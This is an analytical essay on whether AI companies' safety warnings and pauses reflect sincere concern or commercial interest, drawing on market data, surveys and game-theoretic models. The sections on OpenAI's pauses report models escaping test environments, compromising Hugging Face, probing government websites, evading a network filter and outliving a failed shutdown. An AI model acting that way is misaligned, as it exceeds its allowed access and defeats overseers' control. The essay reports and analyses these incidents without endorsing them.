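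His proposals would help open-weight developers catch up by slowing the frontier, but would also slow those developers by testing their models once they got close. Nobody has shown which effect would be larger. It would be informative to see whether Anthropic still supported a slowdown if Congress removed the tests for open-weight models, because Anthropic would then be slowed down without that protection from free competitors.

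### Do warnings make a company more valuable?

If warnings are advertising, they should make the company that issues them worth more, or at least its executives should expect them to. Economists can look for such an effect with an event study, which compares how a share price moved when some news came out with how it would probably have moved anyway:

AR = R − (α + β × Rm)

AR is the abnormal return, the part of the day's change in the company's share price (R) that the change in the market as a whole (Rm) doesn't explain. The researcher estimates α and β from the company's earlier returns, usually over several months. If warnings work as advertising for investors, the average abnormal return over many warnings should be positive and too large to put down to chance.

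Nobody appears to have published such a study of AI companies' warnings. The closest is probably *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026), which used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to test whether investors demand higher returns on stocks that are sensitive to news about AI risk. It found reliable evidence of this only for the misinformation category, where the peaks came mainly from news about AI laws and policy. The method produced no usable measure for news about the safety and failures of AI systems, the category closest to the companies' warnings.

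A proper study has been nearly impossible because the companies that warn most were private. We have some evidence from September 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown on a Saturday and Altman and Elon Musk backed him. The following Monday, Nvidia fell 3.4 per cent and the S&P 500 fell 0.5 per cent, according to AP's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026). If we assume that α is zero and that Nvidia usually moves twice as far as the market, its abnormal return was −3.4 − (2 × −0.5), or −2.4 per cent. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were up that morning. Roytburg quotes the analyst Gil Luria as saying that if progress slows, these companies can stop building data centres and collect the profits from the ones they have.

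None of this measures what the warning did for Anthropic. The nearest thing to a market price for the labs is the price of contracts tied to them on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency trading platform. In *三巨头支持“放缓”、OpenAI推迟IPO*, published on a Chinese financial news site, 张 reports that the Anthropic contracts fell 2.8 per cent and the OpenAI contracts fell 7 per cent. These falls are weak evidence against the advertising story. Altman had just said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, which could explain much of the larger fall. The Monday prices are also hard to interpret, because oil was above $108 a barrel and investors expected interest rates to rise.

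Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and the shares jumped, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Defenders of the advertising story can fairly cite this jump, but one rise and one fall don't show a pattern, and eleven days is too short to learn how a stock normally behaves. The announcement also came in an essay that contained warnings and a plan for regulation. Investors may have liked the extra security work or the prospect of lower spending, or they may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be powerful.

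Alexander argues that if these corporate plots were real, they "would be incredibly dumb". There are good reasons to agree. The CNBC reporter Deirdre Bosa, whom 张 quotes, thinks "we need to slow down" is a very hard story to sell to investors, because the labs' valuations depend on staying ahead. Kahn reports that the investor Gavin Baker complained to Sacks and his co-hosts that Amodei was turning the public against AI and making data centres harder to build. Amodei denies that warnings are the main reason for the public's distrust. But if Baker is right, a company that warns people in order to sell them AI is damaging its own market.

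However, showing that a plan was foolish doesn't show that nobody had it. Executives who issued a warning in September could not have known how the markets would respond. Seeking some other advantages also wouldn't look foolish. Support for regulation improved Philip Morris's image, for example, and some traders suspected in September that the labs wanted an excuse to cut spending, since slowing down for safety sounds better than running out of money. Alexander's argument works well against the idea that frightening people is an easy way to raise a share price, but it is much weaker against Sacks's view that the benefit would come from a law.

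### Who gains from having no rule

The same test applies to companies that oppose regulation. Nvidia profits from the race to build more powerful AI, and Luria expects a slowdown to hurt sellers of chips and other infrastructure far more than the companies that buy from them. By this test, Nvidia has at least as clear an interest in playing down the danger as Anthropic has in emphasising it.

A developer with no safety programme also gains if no law is passed. If Anthropic already spends the assumed $10 million a year on safety work and a competitor spends nothing, a law that requires the work costs Anthropic nothing extra and costs the competitor $10 million a year. Without the law, the competitor keeps that advantage. Critics who count Anthropic's gain from the law as evidence against its sincerity should count the competitor's gain from having no law as equally good evidence against the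 competitor's sincerity.

The interests of other opponents are less obvious. Meta opposed SB 1047, but its shares rose when a slowdown seemed more likely, and Ives thought it could use a slowdown to catch up. It may gain from some limits on the frontier and lose from others. Andreessen Horowitz's founders fund the campaign to override state AI laws. If exemptions protected startups, a firm that invests in startups would have little reason to oppose state laws so strongly. Perhaps its founders share the startups' doubts about exemptions, or expect the companies they back to outgrow the exemptions. They may also simply believe that state regulation is bad for the country.

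A company's potential gain from a rule doesn't show that it supports the rule for profit. Almost any decision about AI regulation will make money for somebody, so a critic who looks for a beneficiary will nearly always find one. A clear loss is better evidence about motive. If a company supports a rule that it expects to cost it more than it costs its competitors, it isn't trying to shut them out, though it could still want good publicity or easier recruitment.

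## Checking whether the belief came before the interest and whether outsiders share it

A company's leaders may have believed in a danger long before they could profit from saying so. Old statements can help settle this, because nobody could have invented a fear in 2013 to serve a company founded in 2021. Similarly, if many people with nothing to sell are also worried, an executive's worry doesn't need a commercial explanation.

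Alexander relies on both arguments when he calls the stories about corporate plots "clearly false". The arguments rule out the simplest of those stories, but he overstates some of the evidence.

### What the founders said early on

In October 2013 Dario Amodei was a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. That month he took part in a long argument about dangerous AI with four other people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that worked on the problem. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript the following January.

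Before he had a company, Amodei took the dangers of AI seriously but often argued the sceptical side, so Alexander isn't quite right that the heads of AI companies gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. Yudkowsky, for example, imagined an AI that aims for smiling faces instead of human happiness and ends up covering the universe with them. According to MIRI's summary, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, thought this kind of failure implausible. Amodei also suggested that many of the AIs that might end the world would understand it so poorly that they would fail first.

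By July 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he said he saw no reason in principle why artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people at every kind of task) couldn't destroy humanity. But he called this a "tail risk" and thought the most likely outcome might be that things turn out fine. He compared safety research to installing a fire alarm and said he wasn't trying to slow AI down.

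A cynic may find it suspicious that Amodei has become much more alarmed since co-founding an AI company, but his growing alarm fits a condition he named years earlier. *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, a blogger's notes from 2017, summarises his view that the risk is "much higher" if AGI arrives soon, perhaps because it needs only extensions of existing methods and a lot of scaling. AI has since advanced quickly, largely by scaling.

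The 2013 conversation is the better evidence of disinterest, because by 2017 Amodei had a job that depended on people caring about AI safety. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 biophysicists with no real concern about AI would have joined such a conversation, compared with one in ten of those who had some. The likelihood ratio would be 100, which would make the conversation very strong evidence against the idea that he made up his concern later. But a man who was concerned then and has mixed motives now would have been just as likely to take part, so the ratio for telling sincere from mixed motives is about 1.

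Sam Altman's early warnings were stronger than Amodei's. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from early 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, which reprints the post, notes that he wrote it before OpenAI existed.

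The founding date is a generous cut-off, though, since Altman had proposed an AI lab to Elon Musk by May 2015. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quotes him predicting at a conference that AI would most likely end the world but would produce "great companies" first. Altman was running Y Combinator, which invests in startups, at the time, and he said he had just invested in a company doing AI safety research. He therefore already had both the fear and a financial interest in June 2015, and he was quite open about having both.

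Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on the risks of AI by August 2015, four months before he and Altman launched OpenAI. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the annual budgets of two of the field's main institutes at about $1 million each, a tenth of Musk's gift. A gift that large is better evidence that he believed in the risks than a speech would be.

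Musk has been afraid of AI throughout, but that fear has led him to support nearly opposite policies since then. When he and Altman launched OpenAI that December, he said "we want AI to be widespread". The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* quotes this remark and compares making AI widespread to sending every household instructions for building a nuclear bomb. In 2023 Musk signed a call for a moratorium.

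Demis Hassabis is harder to judge by this test because he co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and has given most of his public warnings about AI since then. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that DeepMind had a safety team and a focus on safety much like OpenAI's. The concern therefore predates the current fight over regulation, but Google already owned DeepMind by 2017.

Opponents of regulation should face the same test. Yann LeCun was already dismissing fears of AI when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, so he didn't adopt that view to help the company he runs now. But Meta also had an interest in the public not fearing AI. Marc Andreessen has been building or funding technology companies since the 1990s, so it is hard to find a time when he had nothing to gain from enthusiasm about technology. People who went into the business early have no disinterested period to check, but that isn't evidence that Andreessen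 or Hassabis is insincere.

### What researchers outside the labs think

For outsiders' views, Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which the research group AI Impacts questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. He describes most of them as academics with no company affiliation. Over half of the respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research.

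Such numbers are only as reliable as the sample. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at any of five leading conferences or in one journal, according to its *FAQ*, which describes the other years' surveys as very similar. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15 per cent.

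People who choose to answer a survey may differ from those who don't. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard were asked beforehand for the chance of extinction or disempowerment, and their answers averaged 50.5 per cent. The researchers in the 2023 survey averaged 16.2 per cent on a very similar question. Self-selection probably explains much of that gap, and it could have inflated the researchers' average too.

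AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and by paying people to take part. 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. The best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, because they are unlikely to have filled in the survey to publicise a danger they had barely considered. Their median estimate was 5 per cent, the same as everyone else's.

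In 2023, 38 per cent of about 2,700 survey respondents, or roughly 1,000 researchers, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the danger was negligible, that is far too many people to attribute to a few companies' marketing, though they may be a minority of the field.

Alexander goes further, saying that experts outside the big companies are "just as concerned" as those inside. AI Impacts compared respondents from industry and universities in 2023 and found that both groups gave medians of at least 5 per cent. This shows that the worry isn't confined to industry, but not that the two groups are equally worried, since one median could be well above the other. "Industry" also covers many people who don't work at a frontier lab.

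The exact percentages deserve little weight. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents different wordings of the question. Of those asked about extinction or disempowerment from any future advance in AI, 47 per cent put the chance above 10 per cent. The figure was 51 per cent among those asked about the same outcome only as a result of people losing control of AI. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more probable than the same disaster from any cause, so at least some of these answers are rough guesses.

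Some outsiders are much less worried. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent. The AI experts in that study said 3 per cent. Superforecasters have little obvious reason to favour either answer, so their estimate is a good reason to doubt the higher numbers, but it has almost no bearing on whether Amodei means what he says.

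*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known individuals' estimates of the danger from AI. Amodei's is between 10 and 25 per cent, and Yudkowsky's is above 95 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, Bengio's is 20 per cent and LeCun's is less than 0.01 per cent. Amodei's figure doesn't stand out from those of people who have no AI company, though one might expect it to if he were inflating the danger to sell AI. However, a short list of famous people can't replace a proper sample.

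Researchers who share the companies' fear also don't necessarily support their policies. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 35 per cent chose a slower pace and 39 per cent a faster one. Seventy per cent wanted safety research to have more priority, but researchers have an ordinary professional reason to want more research. Fifty-five per cent thought that other people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the field. Many respondents may have changed their minds since 2023, but Amodei can't cite these answers as support for a slowdown.

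The histories of tobacco and CFCs gave no reliable starting probability that an AI executive is sincere. The survey helps by showing that serious concern about AI is common among people who understand the technology, so an observer should begin by expecting a good many executives to share it. The survey still doesn't give a starting probability that their policy requests are sincere.

### People who left

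Several people have given up good jobs, a sacrifice that answering a survey doesn't require. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full time. Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but this became true of Hinton only when he resigned. Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a nonprofit. He later put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at 50/50.

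Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is the clearest case because there is a figure for what he risked. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. The amount he was prepared to lose matters for judging his sincerity, whether or not he lost it. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026, but that figure is Alexander's guess.

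Both men may have gained something in return. Kokotajlo started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and such a nonprofit needs donors who are worried about it. Coxon became famous. Still, someone who mainly wanted money would have done better to keep quiet and keep the shares, so a cynic must assume they valued attention very highly.

Resignations are also better evidence about the people who resign than about those who stay. Coxon said that Anthropic was "gambling with our lives". That could be true whether Amodei privately thinks the danger is small or fully believes his own warnings and builds the models anyway.

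A company can make use of a sincere critic. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the labs treated Coxon's resignation as an opportunity to show off their safety work while seeking new capital. Coxon had called for a pause in development, so his aims may not have matched theirs.

People who leave the labs also don't all agree with one another. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing dangers, such as military AI that is being used to kill people. Anyone who counts Kokotajlo and Coxon as insiders free to tell the truth should count her too. Her complaint doesn't contradict their fears, but it supports the view that the labs find those fears easier to discuss than some others.

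### Shared circles

Outsiders are less useful as a check if they have the same friends and funders as the companies. Some evidence supports Karpf's complaint that the AI safety community is a single intellectual movement. MIRI described the five people in the 2013 conversation as members of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One of them, Holden Karnofsky, then co-led GiveWell, a charity evaluator from which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy later grew. Open Philanthropy, which got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, helped pay for the 2023 survey. Amodei had named Moskovitz in 2017 as one of OpenAI's main donors. The survey's acknowledgements include Kokotajlo and Scott Siskind, who writes as Scott Alexander.

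These connections are a good reason not to treat Amodei, Kokotajlo and Alexander as three independent witnesses. They are a much weaker reason to doubt the survey results. A funder can decide which questions researchers are asked, but it would struggle to influence the answers of thousands of strangers, many of whom had hardly thought about the subject. AI Impacts also says that, to reduce bias, it spends much of the money on paying respondents. Hinton and Bengio are also hard to dismiss as products of this circle, since they were famous long before it had money to give away.

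People who feared AI were more likely than others to start labs devoted to making it safe, so we would expect those labs' leaders to agree that AI is dangerous even if they were all wrong. This selection effect makes their agreement weak evidence of the danger. It doesn't count against their sincerity, because in this account the belief led them to start the companies.

Selection may also have favoured people who thought the danger was manageable. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that the problem was desperately hard. Amodei was more relaxed about it, and he was the one who went on to run a frontier lab. A founder can be sincere and still be unusually optimistic about his own ability to build the technology safely.

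### Old beliefs and new policies

Early statements and outside opinion make it very unlikely that the labs invented the danger to advertise their products. They count much less against Sacks's argument, because he could grant that Amodei has worried about AI since 2013 and still say that Amodei now wants rules that suit Anthropic.

Amodei wanted some of the same things before he co-founded Anthropic. He told Wiblin in 2017 that his team was thinking about how to get rival AI organisations to cooperate. Alexander quotes a New Yorker article about Page Hedley, a lawyer Amodei hired at OpenAI that year. Hedley proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. According to Hedley, OpenAI president Greg Brockman kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

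Amodei's calls to slow AI down and to let the government block a model are newer than Anthropic, so his early statements can't show that the company's interests played no part in those calls. His early statements also can't explain when he chooses to speak. The Associated Press suggested that the labs' warnings in September 2026 were related to the coming elections and stock market listings, and Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. The reply is accurate, but having held a belief for 13 years doesn't explain why someone emphasizes it more at a particular time.

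## Weighing actions that cost the company something

An executive who has feared AI for years may still be exaggerating the danger now, and further statements from him won't settle whether he is. His company's sacrifices are better evidence, as long as an insincere company would not have made them.

### When an action separates sincere firms from insincere ones

Suppose a firm is considering a safety measure, such as holding back a model. Let c be what the measure costs the firm, b what the firm gains if people come to believe it is sincere, and v the value a sincere firm puts on the reduced risk. An insincere firm doesn't care about the risk, so it gains b − c. A sincere firm gains b + v − c. The measure tells us which kind of firm we are looking at only if the sincere firm would take it and the insincere one would not, which requires

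b < c ≤ b + v

The table takes b as $200 million and v as $300 million.

| Cost of the measure | Insincere firm's net gain | Sincere firm's net gain | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | $400 million | Both |
| $400 million | −$200 million | $100 million | Only the sincere firm |
| $600 million | −$400 million | −$100 million | Neither |

We learn nothing about a firm's motives when it adopts a measure that costs $100 million, because a good reputation is worth more than that to either firm. We also learn nothing when it refuses the $600 million measure, because both would refuse. A firm with mixed motives might value the reduced risk at only $100 million and its reputation at $200 million. It would pay up to $300 million, so a sacrifice of $250 million would show that a firm cares about the risk, but not that it cares very much.

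The relevant cost is what remains after subtracting side benefits. If a $400 million measure also saves the firm from a $250 million lawsuit, its net cost is $150 million, and an insincere firm would take it too.

When a firm bears a cost also matters. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses games from the study of war, in which one state tries to convince another that it would not abuse very powerful AI. It distinguishes four kinds of cost, which also apply to companies. A firm bears a sunk cost at the start and can't recover it, while it bears instalment costs over time. A firm that ties its hands bears a cost only if it breaks its word. Reducible costs fall at the start, but the firm can partly recover them later.

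We have to ask separately whether an action was costly to the firm and whether it reduced the risk. The v in the model is the firm's own estimate, so a sincere firm can spend a lot of money on a measure that doesn't work. A cheap repair can also prevent a disaster, even if the firm making it is insincere.

### How a race makes honest warnings look manipulative

A lab's competitors have a special reason to distrust its warnings. If Anthropic persuades OpenAI to stop and spend money on safety, Anthropic gains a competitive advantage whether or not the danger is real, so it has a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI knows this and may discount the warning even when Anthropic is honest.

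*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, analyses this problem using a model of two competing labs. Each lab has a private early warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

The first result is a "hysteresis trap", named for the tendency of a system to stay as it was after conditions have changed. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it sets too high a threshold of risk for acting, and the labs then don't act together even when warnings are compelling. The second result is that labs can destroy trust in the evidence they share if they choose what to disclose so as to make a warning sound more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it for itself.

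A rival might also believe a warning completely and speed up because of it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can publish proof of a dangerous capability. Publication helps defenders, but it also leads a competitor to think the lab is ahead. The most advanced labs have the most to lose if a competitor speeds up, so they keep quiet more often.

Rewarding labs for warnings can make this worse. Suppose 60 per cent of the labs that find such proof are advanced, and a rival speeds up only if it thinks a warning is at least 50 per cent likely to have come from an advanced lab. A faster rival costs an advanced lab $400 million and a less advanced one $200 million, and preparing a report costs anything up to $1 billion. If the reward for reporting doubles from $200 million to $400 million, Ding's formulas imply that twice as many labs report, but the rival speeds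 up after half of the warnings instead of a quarter. The chance that a discovery leads to a faster race therefore rises from 3 per cent to 12 per cent.

Ding also shows when a costly warning is good evidence of reduced risk. If a lab's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt the lab too, it will warn only when the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. If the lab also gains publicity or a subsidy, the warning is no longer good evidence, because the lab may publish it for the reward even if it does more harm than good.

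### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the flaws. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Fable 5 passes sensitive cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's Dianne Penn called the June release "deliberately more conservative", Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

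Nobody has published an estimate of what the two months cost. Anthropic could have widened access at any time, and it got a great deal of attention for a product that most people could not yet buy. The announcement also summarized the model's benchmark scores, which defenders had little need for when repairing their software. So the restricted release is fairly weak evidence that Anthropic was sincere. It is much better evidence that risk was reduced, because defenders could start repairing particular flaws before everyone had access to a model that could find them.

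Altman's remark looks worse in hindsight. By August, OpenAI was slowing the release of its own model, Astra, because of what a hacker might do with it. As the ICML paper would lead us to expect, a rival found this danger easier to believe once it had seen something similar in its own tests.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In a July accident, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that in response, the company spent two weeks without training its latest models by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Smaller-scale work then resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In that announcement, OpenAI also rated the hacking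 ability of its model Astra "Critical", the first time it had given a model this rating, and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Astra was out by 11 September.

OpenAI says it incurred "great cost and delays" but gives no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports an outside estimate that investigating the accident took $4 million to $15 million of computing. Even the higher figure is about 0.2 per cent of the $6.7 billion in revenue that OpenAI earned from April to June. The estimate leaves out the cost of the delay. OpenAI now also pays for more monitoring, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors and may well cost more over time than the pause did.

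The pause also had side benefits for OpenAI. A second accident could have been far more expensive. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that some people online suspected "safety" might become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders would struggle to tell such an excuse from a real safety concern. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan, Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company with that shortage has a commercial use for any computing power that a training pause frees up.

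On the other hand, the timing was bad for OpenAI. Its investors were already disappointed that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic. Anthropic had said days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, so OpenAI was slowing down while its main competitor was not. 杨 thought the decision might affect OpenAI's plans to sell shares (*OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*). The pause probably did hurt OpenAI, but after an accident that public, a cynical company would probably have paused too.

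The second pause came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI set that condition and decides when it has met it, so the statement constrains the company only loosely.

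OpenAI's incident report links this pause to an escape five days earlier. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes how a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI decided to start a fresh run instead of resuming that model's training. It gave up what it had spent on the old run, which makes the decision a better signal than a pause after which the same run resumes. But OpenAI hasn't said how far the old run had got, and it may not have wanted to sell a model that had escaped anyway.

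OpenAI's safety work seems to have made its models somewhat safer, though it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on the pauses. In one of the company's own tests, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. But the September escape came only 23 days after the large run restarted, so the new safeguards still had serious gaps. An alarm went off within 15 minutes of the escape, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Repairing the shutdown might reduce the risk a lot at little cost to OpenAI.

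### Anthropic's delay and its pause on releases

In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to make the model better aligned and to better secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

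According to Amodei, no security incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. If so, it is better evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic had no recent accident to answer for. But outsiders have only his word for this, and some doubt that there was a delay at all. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was now using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that somebody inside the company would expose such a blatant deception. That seems likely if the company lied outright, but less likely if the delay merely came at a convenient time. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could confirm when the company had originally planned to start.

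Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He gives no dollar figure, so we have to guess. At August's rate, Anthropic took in about $7.5 billion every six weeks, and it kept selling its existing models. If releasing a new model six weeks late cost it 5 per cent of that revenue, the delay cost about $375 million.

That is close to the $400 million difference between the two firms in the table, but being believed could be worth far more than the $200 million assumed there. Private investors reportedly valued Anthropic at $965 billion in the spring, so a reputation for safety that added only 1 per cent to its value would be worth almost $10 billion. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, according to Reuters figures in Parekh (2026), *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI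 Building AI*. If the delay caused even a small part of that rise, investors thought it would make Anthropic more money than it cost. An insincere company that foresaw this would have announced the same delay, though Amodei could hardly have counted on such a reaction.

The pause on releases may be more expensive than the delay, since a finished model can earn money immediately. The pause is also easier to reverse, and it may help Anthropic keep its staff. VandeHei and Allen report that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop training new models entirely.

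Amodei has said he could delay pretraining again if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. A second delay would be stronger evidence about Anthropic's motives than the first if OpenAI and Google kept training during it. It would further shorten Anthropic's lead of only a few months, and it would be hard to explain as a normal gap between training runs.

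### How much time the delay bought

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated in December that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

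Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Lifland expects this to achieve more. He predicts that if Anthropic kept this up the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its result isn't independent confirmation.

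The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14 days are so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

Häggström wants development to stop, and so does Lifland's group, at least for now, so both might be expected to belittle a small step. But Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and says his own estimate for the pretraining delay is too low, which makes him a more credible critic. His group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows down. A month's delay would matter on that timetable, but two or three days would make little difference.

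These estimates measure time, but Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to improve security and alignment. If the work done in those six weeks stops a foreign government from stealing the next model, the delay will have reduced the risk by far more than three days' worth. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell whether the work is going well. The delay could therefore have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars and achieved almost nothing, or it could have prevented a theft at no net cost once the rise in its share price is counted.

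### What the companies did not give up

In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, within days of publishing warnings that AI was advancing too fast. Anthropic's offering went ahead in November. Both companies also kept releasing more powerful models. The Next Web argues that publishing safety research and calling for international coordination required no sacrifice, and that the real commitments were the share sales and the new models.

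That is a fair description of the June warnings. But cancelling the share sale would have been like the $600 million measure in the table, only far more expensive. Going ahead with the sale shows that there is a limit to what Anthropic would pay to reduce the risk, but not that it would pay nothing.

Stopping alone may also do little good. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each get the full benefit of arriving earlier but bear only part of the danger their speed adds. With three labs, the period of fastest progress takes 18 months if they race and 69 months if they all follow a common rule. In this model, even a lab that understood the danger perfectly would have a reason to race. Continued releases are therefore weak evidence that a lab's leaders don't believe their own warnings, but good evidence that they won't slow down much without a rule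 that binds everyone.

Amodei says that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Since he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind, almost anything short of stopping would be consistent with that position. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Its dispute with the Pentagon may be one example, but the claim is hard to weigh without amounts, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement came with a figure. It is easier to compare what Amodei proposes for everyone with what Anthropic does alone. His proposed law has a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. A sincere company might choose 14 days because it would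 lose its lead if it waited longer alone, but a company that only wanted to look sincere might make the same choice.

The labs' June promotions are harder to excuse than the share sales. Anthropic raised paying customers' weekly limits on its coding tool by 50 per cent, and OpenAI offered businesses two free months of its coding tool. Companies that wanted the race to slow down could have skipped these offers without losing much. Wider use of existing models is less dangerous than training new ones, but it brings in customers and revenue that help pay for that training.

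## What studies of regulatory capture in AI have found

A company can make real sacrifices for safety and still shape a law in its own favour. Researchers who study regulatory capture ask what happened to the law and who caused it. None of the groups that have studied AI has proved that companies captured a policy. They mostly describe pressure for weaker rules, whereas Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking strict ones.

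### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things. The accuser should define the public interest in terms that others could show to be wrong, show that a policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

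A rule that suits a company isn't enough to show regulatory capture, because the public may want the same rule, or officials may have helped the company by mistake. A motive isn't enough either because, as Carpenter and Moss caution, every case looks suspicious if judged by motive alone.

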